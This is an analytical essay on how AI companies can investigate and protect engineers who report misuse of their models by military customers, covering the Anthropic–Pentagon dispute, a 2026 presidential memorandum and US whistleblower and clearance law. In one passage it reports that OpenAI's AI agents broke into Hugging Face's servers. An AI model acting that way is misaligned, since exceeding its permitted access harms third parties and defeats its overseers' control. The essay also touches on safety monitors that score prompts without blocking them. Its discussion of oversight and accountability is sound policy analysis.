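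The EU's AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report violations of the act. This would not help the engineer either, because the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

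## Investigating a report when the customer holds the evidence

After the engineer describes the phone-tracking queries to a cleared company lawyer, the company has only the engineer's recollection. The records that could confirm it are on the customer's network, and the company may have no right to read them.

### What the company can collect itself

The lawyer should start by preserving what the company already has, including the ticket for the original slowdown, staff schedules, records of which model and safeguards the headquarters was using, and any alerts from the company's own classifiers. Lawyers usually tell named employees not to delete particular files, but here that instruction could reveal which headquarters the complaint concerned. The company could instead suspend automatic deletion across all its defence work.

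How much monitoring data the company has depends on who runs the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives one detailed public description, in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security users, runs with a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment. These facts come from Anthropic's declarations. The company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with the military, but the government, which had the opposite interest, did not dispute them.

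An Anthropic investigator would therefore have no alerts to preserve. This is hard to reconcile with Zvi Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic engineers monitoring queries, unless individual engineers saw the queries on the customer's systems with the customer's permission. OpenAI may have more evidence, since it runs its own safety stack in the cloud. But alerts from a classified network would still be classified, and the department might claim the prompts and outputs as government records. If the customer routinely deletes its logs after a month, the company has to choose between losing them and revealing the complaint by asking the customer to keep them. A contract that required the customer to keep all logs for a year would avoid that choice.

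The lawyer can interview other cleared staff on the programme, in an approved room and within each person's need-to-know. These staff may remember similar queries or an explanation an analyst gave them. The lawyer should not ask them to go back into the log, because the company cannot authorise a search of the customer's records. Employees of the prime contractor may know more, but the AI company cannot make them talk.

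Safety researchers could run a useful check without access to the network by inventing phone records for fictional people, then seeing whether the model attaches names to them and whether a classifier flags it. This would show only that the engineer's account is technically possible. The researchers should include the check in a larger set of surveillance tests and ask the company's security staff where to run it, because a test that closely copied a classified task could disclose it.

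A lawyer who has the whole contract can start reviewing it immediately. If the company sells through a prime contractor, the terms on audits and records could be in a government agreement that the lawyer has not seen. The lawyer can still work out which missing facts would change the legal answer, such as whether the analyst was looking for foreign agents or protesters, so that the company knows what it most needs to ask.

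The company can also escalate the report to its board. But directors who can see only an unclassified summary would have to decide whether to risk a large contract over an allegation they cannot examine. It would help if at least one independent director already had a clearance and access to the programme.

In the hypothetical case, the company could probably establish only some of the important facts without the customer's help:

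| Fact | Could the company establish it alone? |
|---|---|
| The engineer had a work reason to see the log | Yes, from the schedule and the ticket |
| Which model and safeguards the headquarters was using | Yes, if the company keeps deployment records |
| Whether the model can do what the engineer described | Yes, by testing it on invented data |
| What the contract permits | Mostly, unless key terms are in the prime contractor's agreement |
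| How many queries there were, and whose account ran them | Only if cleared staff may read the logs |
| Who ordered the work, and why | No |
| Whether the people named were citizens or permanent residents | No |
| Whether a government lawyer had approved the work | No |
| What anyone did with the results | No |

The company could therefore show that the engineer is credible, but not that the queries were unlawful or breached the contract. It would have to ask the customer or the prime contractor to establish that.

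### Anthropic's question about the Venezuela raid

The best-known example of an AI company reportedly asking such a question followed the US raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's platform. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, an Anthropic employee later asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used the model. The Journal could not establish exactly what Claude had done.

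The government's account emerged in stages. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), published on 13 February, quoted a senior administration official who said that the question had caused "real concerns" and that the Pentagon would re-evaluate the partnership. Fox News quoted the official as saying the question implied that Anthropic "might not approve if it was" used in the raid. Two days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who described the exchange as one between executives of the two companies. In March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, alleged that Palantir had told the department about the inquiry.

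Anthropic rejected this account, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with industry partners (Fortune, 2026). It had earlier told Fox News Digital, in a statement carried by WFMD, that it could not comment on any particular operation, but that all uses had to comply with its usage policies and it worked closely with partners to ensure this. A company that cannot view prompts would seem to need some information from its partners to ensure compliance.

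The court record narrows the disagreement but does not settle it. Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The district court does not name the operation or the vendor, but the description closely matches the Venezuela reports. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and nobody disputes that chief executive Dario Amodei told the department the company had no objection. Both sides could be describing the same short conversation, which one side remembers as routine but the other took as a protest.

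If the engineer's employer questions a prime contractor informally, it should expect the customer to hear about it, perhaps in more hostile terms. It would be safer to send the contracting officer a written question under a contract clause stating that a question is not an objection. The company could also ask every defence customer the same compliance questions each quarter, so that no single inquiry suggests that someone has complained.

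### The contract dispute and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about the contract when the raid took place. According to the district court, the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all usage restrictions in a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line, an idea a commander would have good reason to dislike.

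On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and declared that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

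One of the statutes Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In his four-page justification, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during military operations when its contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted that use. The department therefore treated a question about use as evidence of a security threat. It also cited the usage restrictions and Anthropic's public statements, so the question alone might not have led to the designation.

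### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two separate statutes, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also rejected the idea that a vendor becomes a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

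The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work.

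On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

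Lin's ruling is reassuring for a company that wants to question a customer, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling currently keeps Anthropic out of defence work. The majority said it feared tampering with the model, so the decision does not establish that a question alone justifies exclusion. A cautious company lawyer would still warn the board that repeated questions and a dispute over contract terms could together lead to the loss of the company's defence business.

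### Claude and the Minab school strike

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 raised the same problem with far more at stake. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to a November 2026 Newsweek article. The article also cites press reports blaming outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The military was using Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir denies that there is any evidence its software was at fault. In June, The Next Web reported Amodei as saying that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

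Amodei's answer is credible because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Cleared staff at Anthropic might know more than their chief executive, and after the Venezuela dispute the company had an obvious reason not to ask. The military gives a similar assurance that people make the final decisions in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But a person making the final decision can still rely on a mistaken summary or target list from a model. Newsweek noted that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

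### Remedies and the June 2026 memorandum

If the company concludes that misuse probably happened, the mildest remedy is to ask the customer to correct it. The headquarters could stop the queries, delete the names and report the matter to its oversight officials. The company can ask for this without proving its case, but it depends on the customer to act and to confirm that it has.

The company could also tighten its safeguards, withdraw its staff or terminate the contract. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, makes each of these harder. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which their personnel depend, or prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's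 knowledge and approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether approval would also permit a company to disable a system. According to the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, prior approval is enough for either disabling or modifying one. The instruction is addressed to agencies, so a company would normally encounter it as a contract clause.

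Such a clause could undercut OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack. If OpenAI changed a classifier so that the model refused to link names to location data, the department could call this a material modification, or say that it prevented the system's use. OpenAI would then need approval from the customer it suspected of misuse, and would probably have to explain why it wanted the change. An adjustment minor enough not to be "material" might not stop the queries. Anthropic has fewer options because it cannot update a deployed Claude model. It would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before accepting.

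The memorandum does not mention withdrawing staff, but if the system worked badly without its engineers, the department could argue that their departure had degraded it. By withdrawing them, the company would also lose the people most likely to notice whether the misuse had stopped.

The effect of termination depends on where the model runs. OpenAI says it could terminate over a violation. In a cloud-only deployment, that could cut off the customer at once, and the memorandum is meant to prevent such a sudden cutoff. A static model on the customer's own systems might keep running after the relationship breaks down. When Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic, he still demanded up to six more months of service. A planned handover would be less likely to provoke a fight, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with one.

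As far as the law allows, agencies must also direct the termination of contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The government may terminate a contract for convenience, meaning for its own reasons, or for default, meaning that it blames the contractor, which can damage the contractor's chances of winning other work. An agency may grant a waiver for up to a year, but its head must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

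The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). A single report of misuse should not count, because it is not a repeated pattern. The memorandum's policies also prohibit unlawful surveillance, so a company that reports it is arguably helping to carry them out. But agencies decide what counts as contrary conduct, and the memorandum gives companies no right they can enforce in court. A company would be safer if its contract already described how it would raise and pursue suspected misuse.

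Taking the dispute to Congress has also become riskier. Crowell & Moring reports that an executive order of 20 November 2026 requires contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications the government considers privileged. If a senator asked the engineer's employer about the queries, the customer could learn of the request before the senator received an answer. Crowell & Moring does not mention complaints that employees make themselves.

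### Reliability in war and the critics' reply

The government's case is strongest during combat. Soldiers who have planned an operation around a model cannot replace it at short notice if its supplier has doubts. The company may also be wrong, since its engineer sees only part of the operation. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, and Horowitz, attributes the memorandum to the government's dependence on technology it cannot replicate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

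The Anthropic case offers a partial answer, because Anthropic had no switch that could disable Claude during an operation. The government eventually stopped arguing that it did and focused on the danger of a tampered update. The judges in the D.C. Circuit majority found that argument more persuasive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Testing and a ban on secret changes would address much of this concern, and neither requires a company to stay silent about misuse.

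Other critics doubt that the government will police itself. EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of making commanders accountable for AI but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out such a policy. Nguyen is more sympathetic to the memorandum, but points out that it does not settle who decides what is lawful, and wants Congress to set the limits.

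The need for reliability justifies requiring advance approval for changes that could disrupt a live operation. It is a weaker reason to bar a company from ever restricting queries like those the engineer saw, which could probably stop for a few days without endangering anyone. A contract could prohibit sudden changes but give the customer ten working days to answer a written concern, after which the company could suspend the disputed use with notice. If the government signed such a contract, the company could argue that any later suspension already had the government's knowledge and approval.

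## Protection from retaliation and from loss of clearance

A company that questions a military customer about the phone-tracking queries may come under pressure to replace the engineer who reported them. The engineer's main federal protection is section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which prohibits defence contractors and subcontractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against employees for making certain disclosures. Employees cannot sign these rights away, and the Pentagon must ensure that contractors tell their staff about them in writing.

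### Disclosures that section 4701 protects

The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of at least one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract or grant
- gross waste of the department's funds
- abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a violation of law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

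Protection can cover reports of the customer's wrongdoing as well as the company's. An engineer who thought the queries broke surveillance law could argue that this was a violation related to the contract. The argument would be particularly strong at OpenAI, whose contract requires compliance with the main surveillance statutes. It would still hold if a government lawyer later produced an authorisation, as long as the engineer's belief was reasonable at the time.

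The disclosure must also go to someone on the statute's list. Outside the company, the engineer can tell a member of Congress or a committee's staff, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), a law enforcement official, a court or grand jury, or a department employee who oversees or manages the contract. Inside the company, the recipient must be a manager or other employee responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

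Section 4701 does not protect a report made to the analyst who ran the queries, or to the analyst's commander or the headquarters' lawyer unless they oversee the contract. Yet the Pentagon's directives on law-of-war violations and questionable intelligence activities tell people to report mainly to supervisors, the chain of command and military lawyers. An engineer could follow those directives exactly and still make an unprotected report. A company's procedure should tell staff to send the same report securely to the department's inspector general, which would avoid this problem.

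*Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, part of the Pentagon's procurement rules, also bars the department from awarding a contract to a company whose internal confidentiality agreements stop staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to Pentagon investigators. An AI company with agreements like those that caused the 2024 row at OpenAI would need to check them before bidding.

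### Proving a reprisal

Section 4701 uses the same burdens of proof as the law that protects federal employees. The engineer must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's action. Evidence that the responsible manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. These rules are more generous to the employee than those of ordinary civil litigation, where the employee usually has to prove the whole case.

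A well-run confidential channel makes it harder for an engineer to prove retaliation. If only one cleared lawyer heard the concern, the manager who later dismissed the engineer could truthfully deny knowing about it. The engineer's short unclassified notice would prove that the engineer raised a concern, but not that it was about a violation of law. The lawyer's notes would prove what the concern was about, but they are classified and the company holds them.

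After the meeting, the company could give the engineer an unclassified receipt that records the date, the recipient's job and the statutory category of the disclosure. The company would need to agree the wording with the customer beforehand, as it would for the notice. The receipt would not show who else knew about the disclosure, so the company should also record everyone it told and when.

### From dismissal to court

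Suppose the company dismisses the engineer on 15 January 2027, and the engineer complains of reprisal to the Pentagon's inspector general on 1 March. The main dates would be:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | The company dismisses the engineer |
| 1 March 2027 | The engineer files the complaint |
| 28 August 2027 | The inspector general's 180 days end |
| 27 September 2027 | Day 210: if there is still no order, the engineer can go to court |
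| 27 September 2029 | The two-year period for suing ends, if it began on day 210 |
| 15 January 2030 | The three-year limit for complaining about the dismissal would have expired |

The procurement rules require the engineer to sign this complaint, so it cannot be anonymous. It must identify the contractor, the contract and the person who received the earlier disclosure, and describe that disclosure and the reprisal. It must also name the violation of law behind the disclosure, which is odd because the statute also protects disclosures about waste and danger. The engineer would have to leave classified details out of the complaint or file it through the secure routes. If the inspector general investigates, the company receives notice of the complaint and later a copy of the findings.

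The inspector general can close a complaint without investigating if it is frivolous, does not allege a prohibited reprisal, or repeats a case the complainant has already brought elsewhere. Anyone using the office's complaint statistics to judge an engineer's chances should separate complaints it closed at the start from those it investigated and rejected. The office could close a truthful engineer's complaint at the start simply because the original report concerned a breach of company policy.

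After an investigation, the head of the agency has 30 days to decide whether a reprisal occurred. The agency head can order the company to reinstate the engineer with back pay and other compensation, and to pay the engineer's legal costs. For a Pentagon contract, the agency head runs the organisation that the engineer complained about. If the agency head denies relief or issues no order by day 210, the engineer can sue the company in a federal district court, which considers the case afresh, before a jury if either side asks for one.

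The inspector general can take up to 180 more days, but only if the engineer agrees. A full extension would delay the right to sue until 25 March 2028, more than 14 months after the dismissal. By refusing, the engineer could sue sooner, but might not have an inspector general's report to show the jury. A favourable report would be especially valuable to an engineer without access to the query logs, so an extension might be worth accepting if the investigators were making progress.

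In court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps out evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. This might end a case that depended on the contents of the queries, but a case that needed only the dates of the report and the employee's dismissal would have a better chance.

### Reprisals at the Pentagon's request

Section 4701 prohibits a company from carrying out a reprisal even at a Pentagon official's request, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If a colonel emailed the company to say that headquarters would prefer a different engineer, the company would have a choice, so dismissing the current engineer would still be unlawful. If a contracting officer used a clause in the contract to order the engineer off the network, the company could probably rely on the exception.

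The exception matters a great deal at a military headquarters, because the customer controls the buildings and networks and can easily order the company to remove an engineer from the site. Such an order requires only the engineer's removal, so the company could comply by moving the engineer to equivalent work. If it dismissed the engineer instead, it would have to defend the dismissal as its own decision.

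Both houses of Congress have voted to close this loophole, but in different bills. The Senate passed S. 4631 on 21 May 2026 (text in congress.wiki's *Record*, 2026), and the House passed H.R. 5578 on 20 July (Congressional Record, 2026). Either bill would deny executive branch officials the authority to request a reprisal and allow the agency head to propose discipline for any official who requested one.

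The bills would also protect employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law related to a contract. Section 4701 now protects disclosures but not refusals. In the hypothetical case, a manager might tell the engineer to finish fixing the query slowdown. The engineer could lose the job for refusing, even if the earlier report was a protected disclosure.

The House debated the Senate's bill on 30 November. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the bill passed on a voice vote, but a member then objected that too few colleagues were present, and the House postponed the formal vote. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) lists the formal vote on an amended version for the next day. The Senate would have to approve the amendments before the bill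 could go to the president.

### Work for intelligence agencies

The Senate's bill would also delete section 4701's exclusion for intelligence work, which the House left in place in July. The exclusion denies the section's protection to employees of contractors or subcontractors of an intelligence community element if their disclosure relates to an intelligence element's activity, or if they discovered the information while providing services to one. The intelligence community includes the NSA, the other Pentagon intelligence agencies and the intelligence arms of the military services.

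The engineer's rights can therefore depend on who the customer is. Section 4701 would probably apply if operations staff at a combatant command ran the queries, but it might not if an NSA analyst in the same room ran them. A breach of OpenAI's contract would be easier to show if the queries came from an NSA account, because OpenAI says agencies like the NSA need a separate agreement, but the engineer could also lose protection for reporting the breach.

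The engineer could still argue that OpenAI had no contract or subcontract with any intelligence element, in which case its staff would not be in the excluded group, regardless of who had used the model. But the engineer might be unable to check this, because some of these contracts could be secret even within the company.

A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects people who work for intelligence contractors. Congress extended it to them in January 2018 to fill a perceived gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2018 wording protects lawful disclosures to the head of the contracting agency or a designated employee, the relevant inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. The list does not include the contractor's own compliance staff. An engineer on an intelligence contract should get advice on the current list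 before relying on an internal report alone.

The remedy is also weaker, because section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president and does not let the engineer seek a jury trial, as section 4701 does. A company could partly make up for this by promising staff on intelligence contracts, in terms enforceable in court, the same treatment as their colleagues.

### Other transaction agreements

Section 4701 protects employees of companies that hold a "contract" or a "grant", but it does not mention other transaction agreements, the form that Anthropic's 2025 award took. The law that authorises these agreements describes them as transactions other than contracts, cooperative agreements and grants. On the most natural reading, section 4701 does not protect an engineer whose company works with the Pentagon only under such an agreement.

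The statute's history supports that reading. Congress added employees of grant recipients in 2014 and of personal services contractors in 2016, each time by naming them, which suggests it did not think the existing wording covered every kind of agreement. A court might still read "contract" in its everyday sense, which includes any enforceable bargain, especially since the statute is meant to protect people who report abuse of public money, but it would be risky for an engineer to rely on that. Neither the House's July bill nor the Senate's text would settle the matter, because both would protect contractors and grant recipients without mentioning other transaction agreements.

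The industrial security rule does cover other transaction agreements, so an engineer working under one has the full duty to protect secrets but may lack protection from retaliation. An engineer at a subcontractor could be better protected. If Palantir held an ordinary procurement contract when it supplied Claude to classified users, Anthropic staff working under that contract could have had section 4701 rights that they might lack under Anthropic's own award.

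Most terms of an other transaction agreement are negotiable, so the company and the department could add a ban on retaliation modelled on section 4701. The clause might not give the inspector general the same powers, or the engineer the same right to sue, as the statute does. To make up for that, the company could also promise in its employment contracts not to retaliate.

### Breaches of a red line

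Section 4701 protects reports of unlawful use much better than reports of a breached contract clause. Suppose the phone-tracking queries were lawful but breached OpenAI's surveillance clause of 2 March. The engineer could not honestly call this a violation of law, but might call it an abuse of authority, which the statute defines as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or the successful performance of a contract. A commander who knowingly ignored the clause might meet this definition, but one who sincerely believed that searching purchased data was not surveillance probably would not.

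A report about a use that breached only a company red line would fall outside the list of protected disclosures, unless the use amounted to gross mismanagement or waste, or created a serious danger to the public. This is awkward for OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, because the company cites its cleared staff as a safeguard for its red lines, and federal law protects those staff least when a red line is stricter than the law.

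If the engineer reports only that "this crosses our red line", they may give up protection they could have had by adding a reasonable concern about surveillance law. They should not invent a legal theory, because the belief has to be reasonable, but they do not need to identify the exact statute before asking a lawyer to look.

### Losing a clearance

A company can use the clearance process to punish a cleared engineer without dismissing them first. It could report the engineer's repeated searches of the log as adverse information, and the government might suspend the clearance. The company could then say it had no choice but to let the engineer go.

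Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed in 2012, prohibits retaliation through decisions about access to classified information. Congress wrote similar protection into 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) in 2014. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2014 provision did not mention contractors, and that Congress amended the underlying law in 2018 to deal with that gap. The intelligence community's guidance on the directive, updated in 2016, extends the clearance protection to contractors.

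The remedies are mostly internal to the executive branch. Under the directive, someone who alleges retaliation can use the agency's review process and then ask for a panel of inspectors general, chaired by the intelligence community's inspector general. If the panel finds retaliation, the agency must consider the panel's recommendation but does not have to follow it. The 2014 provision allows neither court review nor a private lawsuit. It lets government employees keep their employment status while they appeal, but this does not help an engineer who works for a company, because the engineer is not a government employee.

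Courts are reluctant to review clearance decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost a job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and a past drinking problem. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that denial. It reasoned that predicting whether someone will protect secrets is a judgment for the executive branch, unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Egan had not reported any wrongdoing, but lower courts have applied the ruling to claims that a clearance decision was discriminatory or retaliatory.

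*Egan* can therefore weaken a section 4701 case, even though the statute lets the engineer sue. The company would argue that it dismisses anyone who can no longer enter the network, and the court could not review the government's decision to suspend the clearance. The engineer would do better to challenge the company's own report to the government. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed an FBI employee's retaliation claim over a security referral only if colleagues had knowingly supplied false information. If courts applied the same test here, an engineer could challenge a knowingly false report but not a hostile report of true facts, such as how often the engineer had opened the log.

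Unlike traditional defence contractors, AI companies do mostly unclassified work, so they could move an engineer with a suspended clearance to a commercial product at the same pay while the government reviewed the case. A company could promise this in advance to anyone who had raised a concern. If it had plenty of unclassified work and still dismissed the engineer, it would find it harder to prove that the dismissal was inevitable.

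### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has also considered a whistleblower law specifically for AI, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposal was still not law in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen it.

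The act would protect an employee who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. Section 4701 already covers dangers to health and safety, but only for people who work for Pentagon contractors or grant recipients, and it does not list national security. The defence bill amendment would cover contractors as well as employees, so it could help an engineer on loan to an AI company. It could also fill the gap for other transaction agreements, because it is meant to protect AI workers in general, however the Pentagon buys the model.

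It would help less with the phone-tracking queries. Tracking thousands of Americans is a serious intrusion, but the engineer would have to explain how it endangered their safety or the nation's security, and the military would probably say that the programme protected both. A report that a targeting model kept mistaking hospitals for barracks would meet that requirement much more easily.

Sayidali and colleagues support the proposal but say it does not yet address every pressure on AI staff. Money is one such pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An engineer with a similar holding might worry more about losing the shares than the salary, particularly after leaving. The House and Senate contractor bills would explicitly protect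 former employees who made their disclosure before leaving.

### What Anthropic's stock listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so its employees can now use the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act protects staff of listed companies from retaliation if they report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of the securities regulator's rules. They can report to a federal agency, to Congress, to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The audit committee of a listed company's board must also provide a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns about accounting and auditing.

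An engineer could not use this law merely because a customer had misused Claude. But if Anthropic told investors that it checked whether military customers obeyed its usage policy, an engineer who knew that the company could not see those customers' prompts could report that it was misleading shareholders. A breach of company policy, which section 4701 generally does not cover, might then be part of a protected disclosure.

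The statement would have to matter to investors. An engineer must file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, compared with three years under section 4701, so one who waited could easily miss the deadline. Sarbanes-Oxley also does not authorize anyone to include classified information in a complaint. Google's parent company, Amazon and Microsoft were publicly listed long before they signed their 2026 classified agreements, so their staff already had its protection.

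### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dispute with three researchers whose dismissal it announced on 1 October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from discipline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

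According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said in a fuller statement on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what each person had done.

The researchers describe three different situations. Korbak had been in contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. He was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he maintains that talking to it was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to Koch,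 Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

If the researchers' accounts are accurate and complete, OpenAI treated them harshly. But OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, and no independent party has reported findings on the dispute. OpenAI's president had signed a White House commitment to outside auditing two days before the announcement, which makes the dismissals look hypocritical but does not show why they happened.

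An earlier case at OpenAI is just as hard to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The burden of proof in section 4701 is designed for cases where an employer may have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has also annoyed it. But the section would help these people only if they had told someone on its list, which does not include METR, about covered wrongdoing connected with a Pentagon contract or grant.

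The October case is weak evidence about OpenAI's formal channels, because none of the published accounts centres on a report to the Integrity Line or to Compliance. It is better evidence about the atmosphere in which staff decide whether to use them. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. The researchers have a grievance, but their fear is reasonable. The possibility that OpenAI might later call a report a mishandling of information could deter an engineer from reporting the phone-tracking queries, even if the engineer did not believe that the company had retaliated in the October case.

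OpenAI could reduce that fear without reopening the case. It could give cleared staff written rules on whom they may tell, what they may share and who can change those permissions. It could also promise not to dismiss anyone solely for an accidental disclosure or access that they reported promptly. An engineer who stumbled on the queries while fixing a slowdown would then have less reason to keep quiet about having seen them.

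## Documents that show a procedure exists and works

A company could publish its written rules on what cleared staff may share, which would make them easy for a journalist or a senator to check. It would take other documents to show that anyone at a military headquarters had read the rules, or that the company had ever acted on a report. Almost everything AI companies have published supports only the weakest claim, that a channel exists.

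### What each kind of document proves

A published policy shows that the company has made a promise. For classified work, the company also needs a list of cleared recipients, showing which programmes each may discuss, and a contract clause in which the customer accepts that hearing such concerns is part of the recipients' job. If either is missing, an engineer could follow the policy and still reach someone who cannot lawfully listen. The company may have to keep the names private, but it could publish the number of recipients and the wording of the clause.

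Training records, notices to employees and hotline tests are evidence that staff can use the channel. A record that someone completed a course is weak evidence, since it may show only that they clicked through the slides. It would be more useful to ask cleared staff three months later whom they may tell about a concern that arises on a Secret network.

AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed from leading AI companies did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. AIWI campaigns on this issue and gives no sample size, so the finding is only suggestive. One former insider also said that managers were automatically told when someone had taken a course on internal whistleblowing, a problem that would not show up in a training record. A company can avoid this problem by making the course compulsory for everyone on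 defence work.

A hotline test is better evidence than either. A volunteer at a customer site could send the standard unclassified notice without warning the recipient, while someone else times how long it takes to get a meeting in an approved room. The test might show that the recipient's access to the programme has lapsed, or that the customer controls the only suitable room.

A company needs records of real cases to show that the channel works. A case log should give the dates of the notice, the first meeting, the decision and any corrective action. Response times are useful, but a company can shorten them by closing cases early, so a reviewer should also read some of the closed files.

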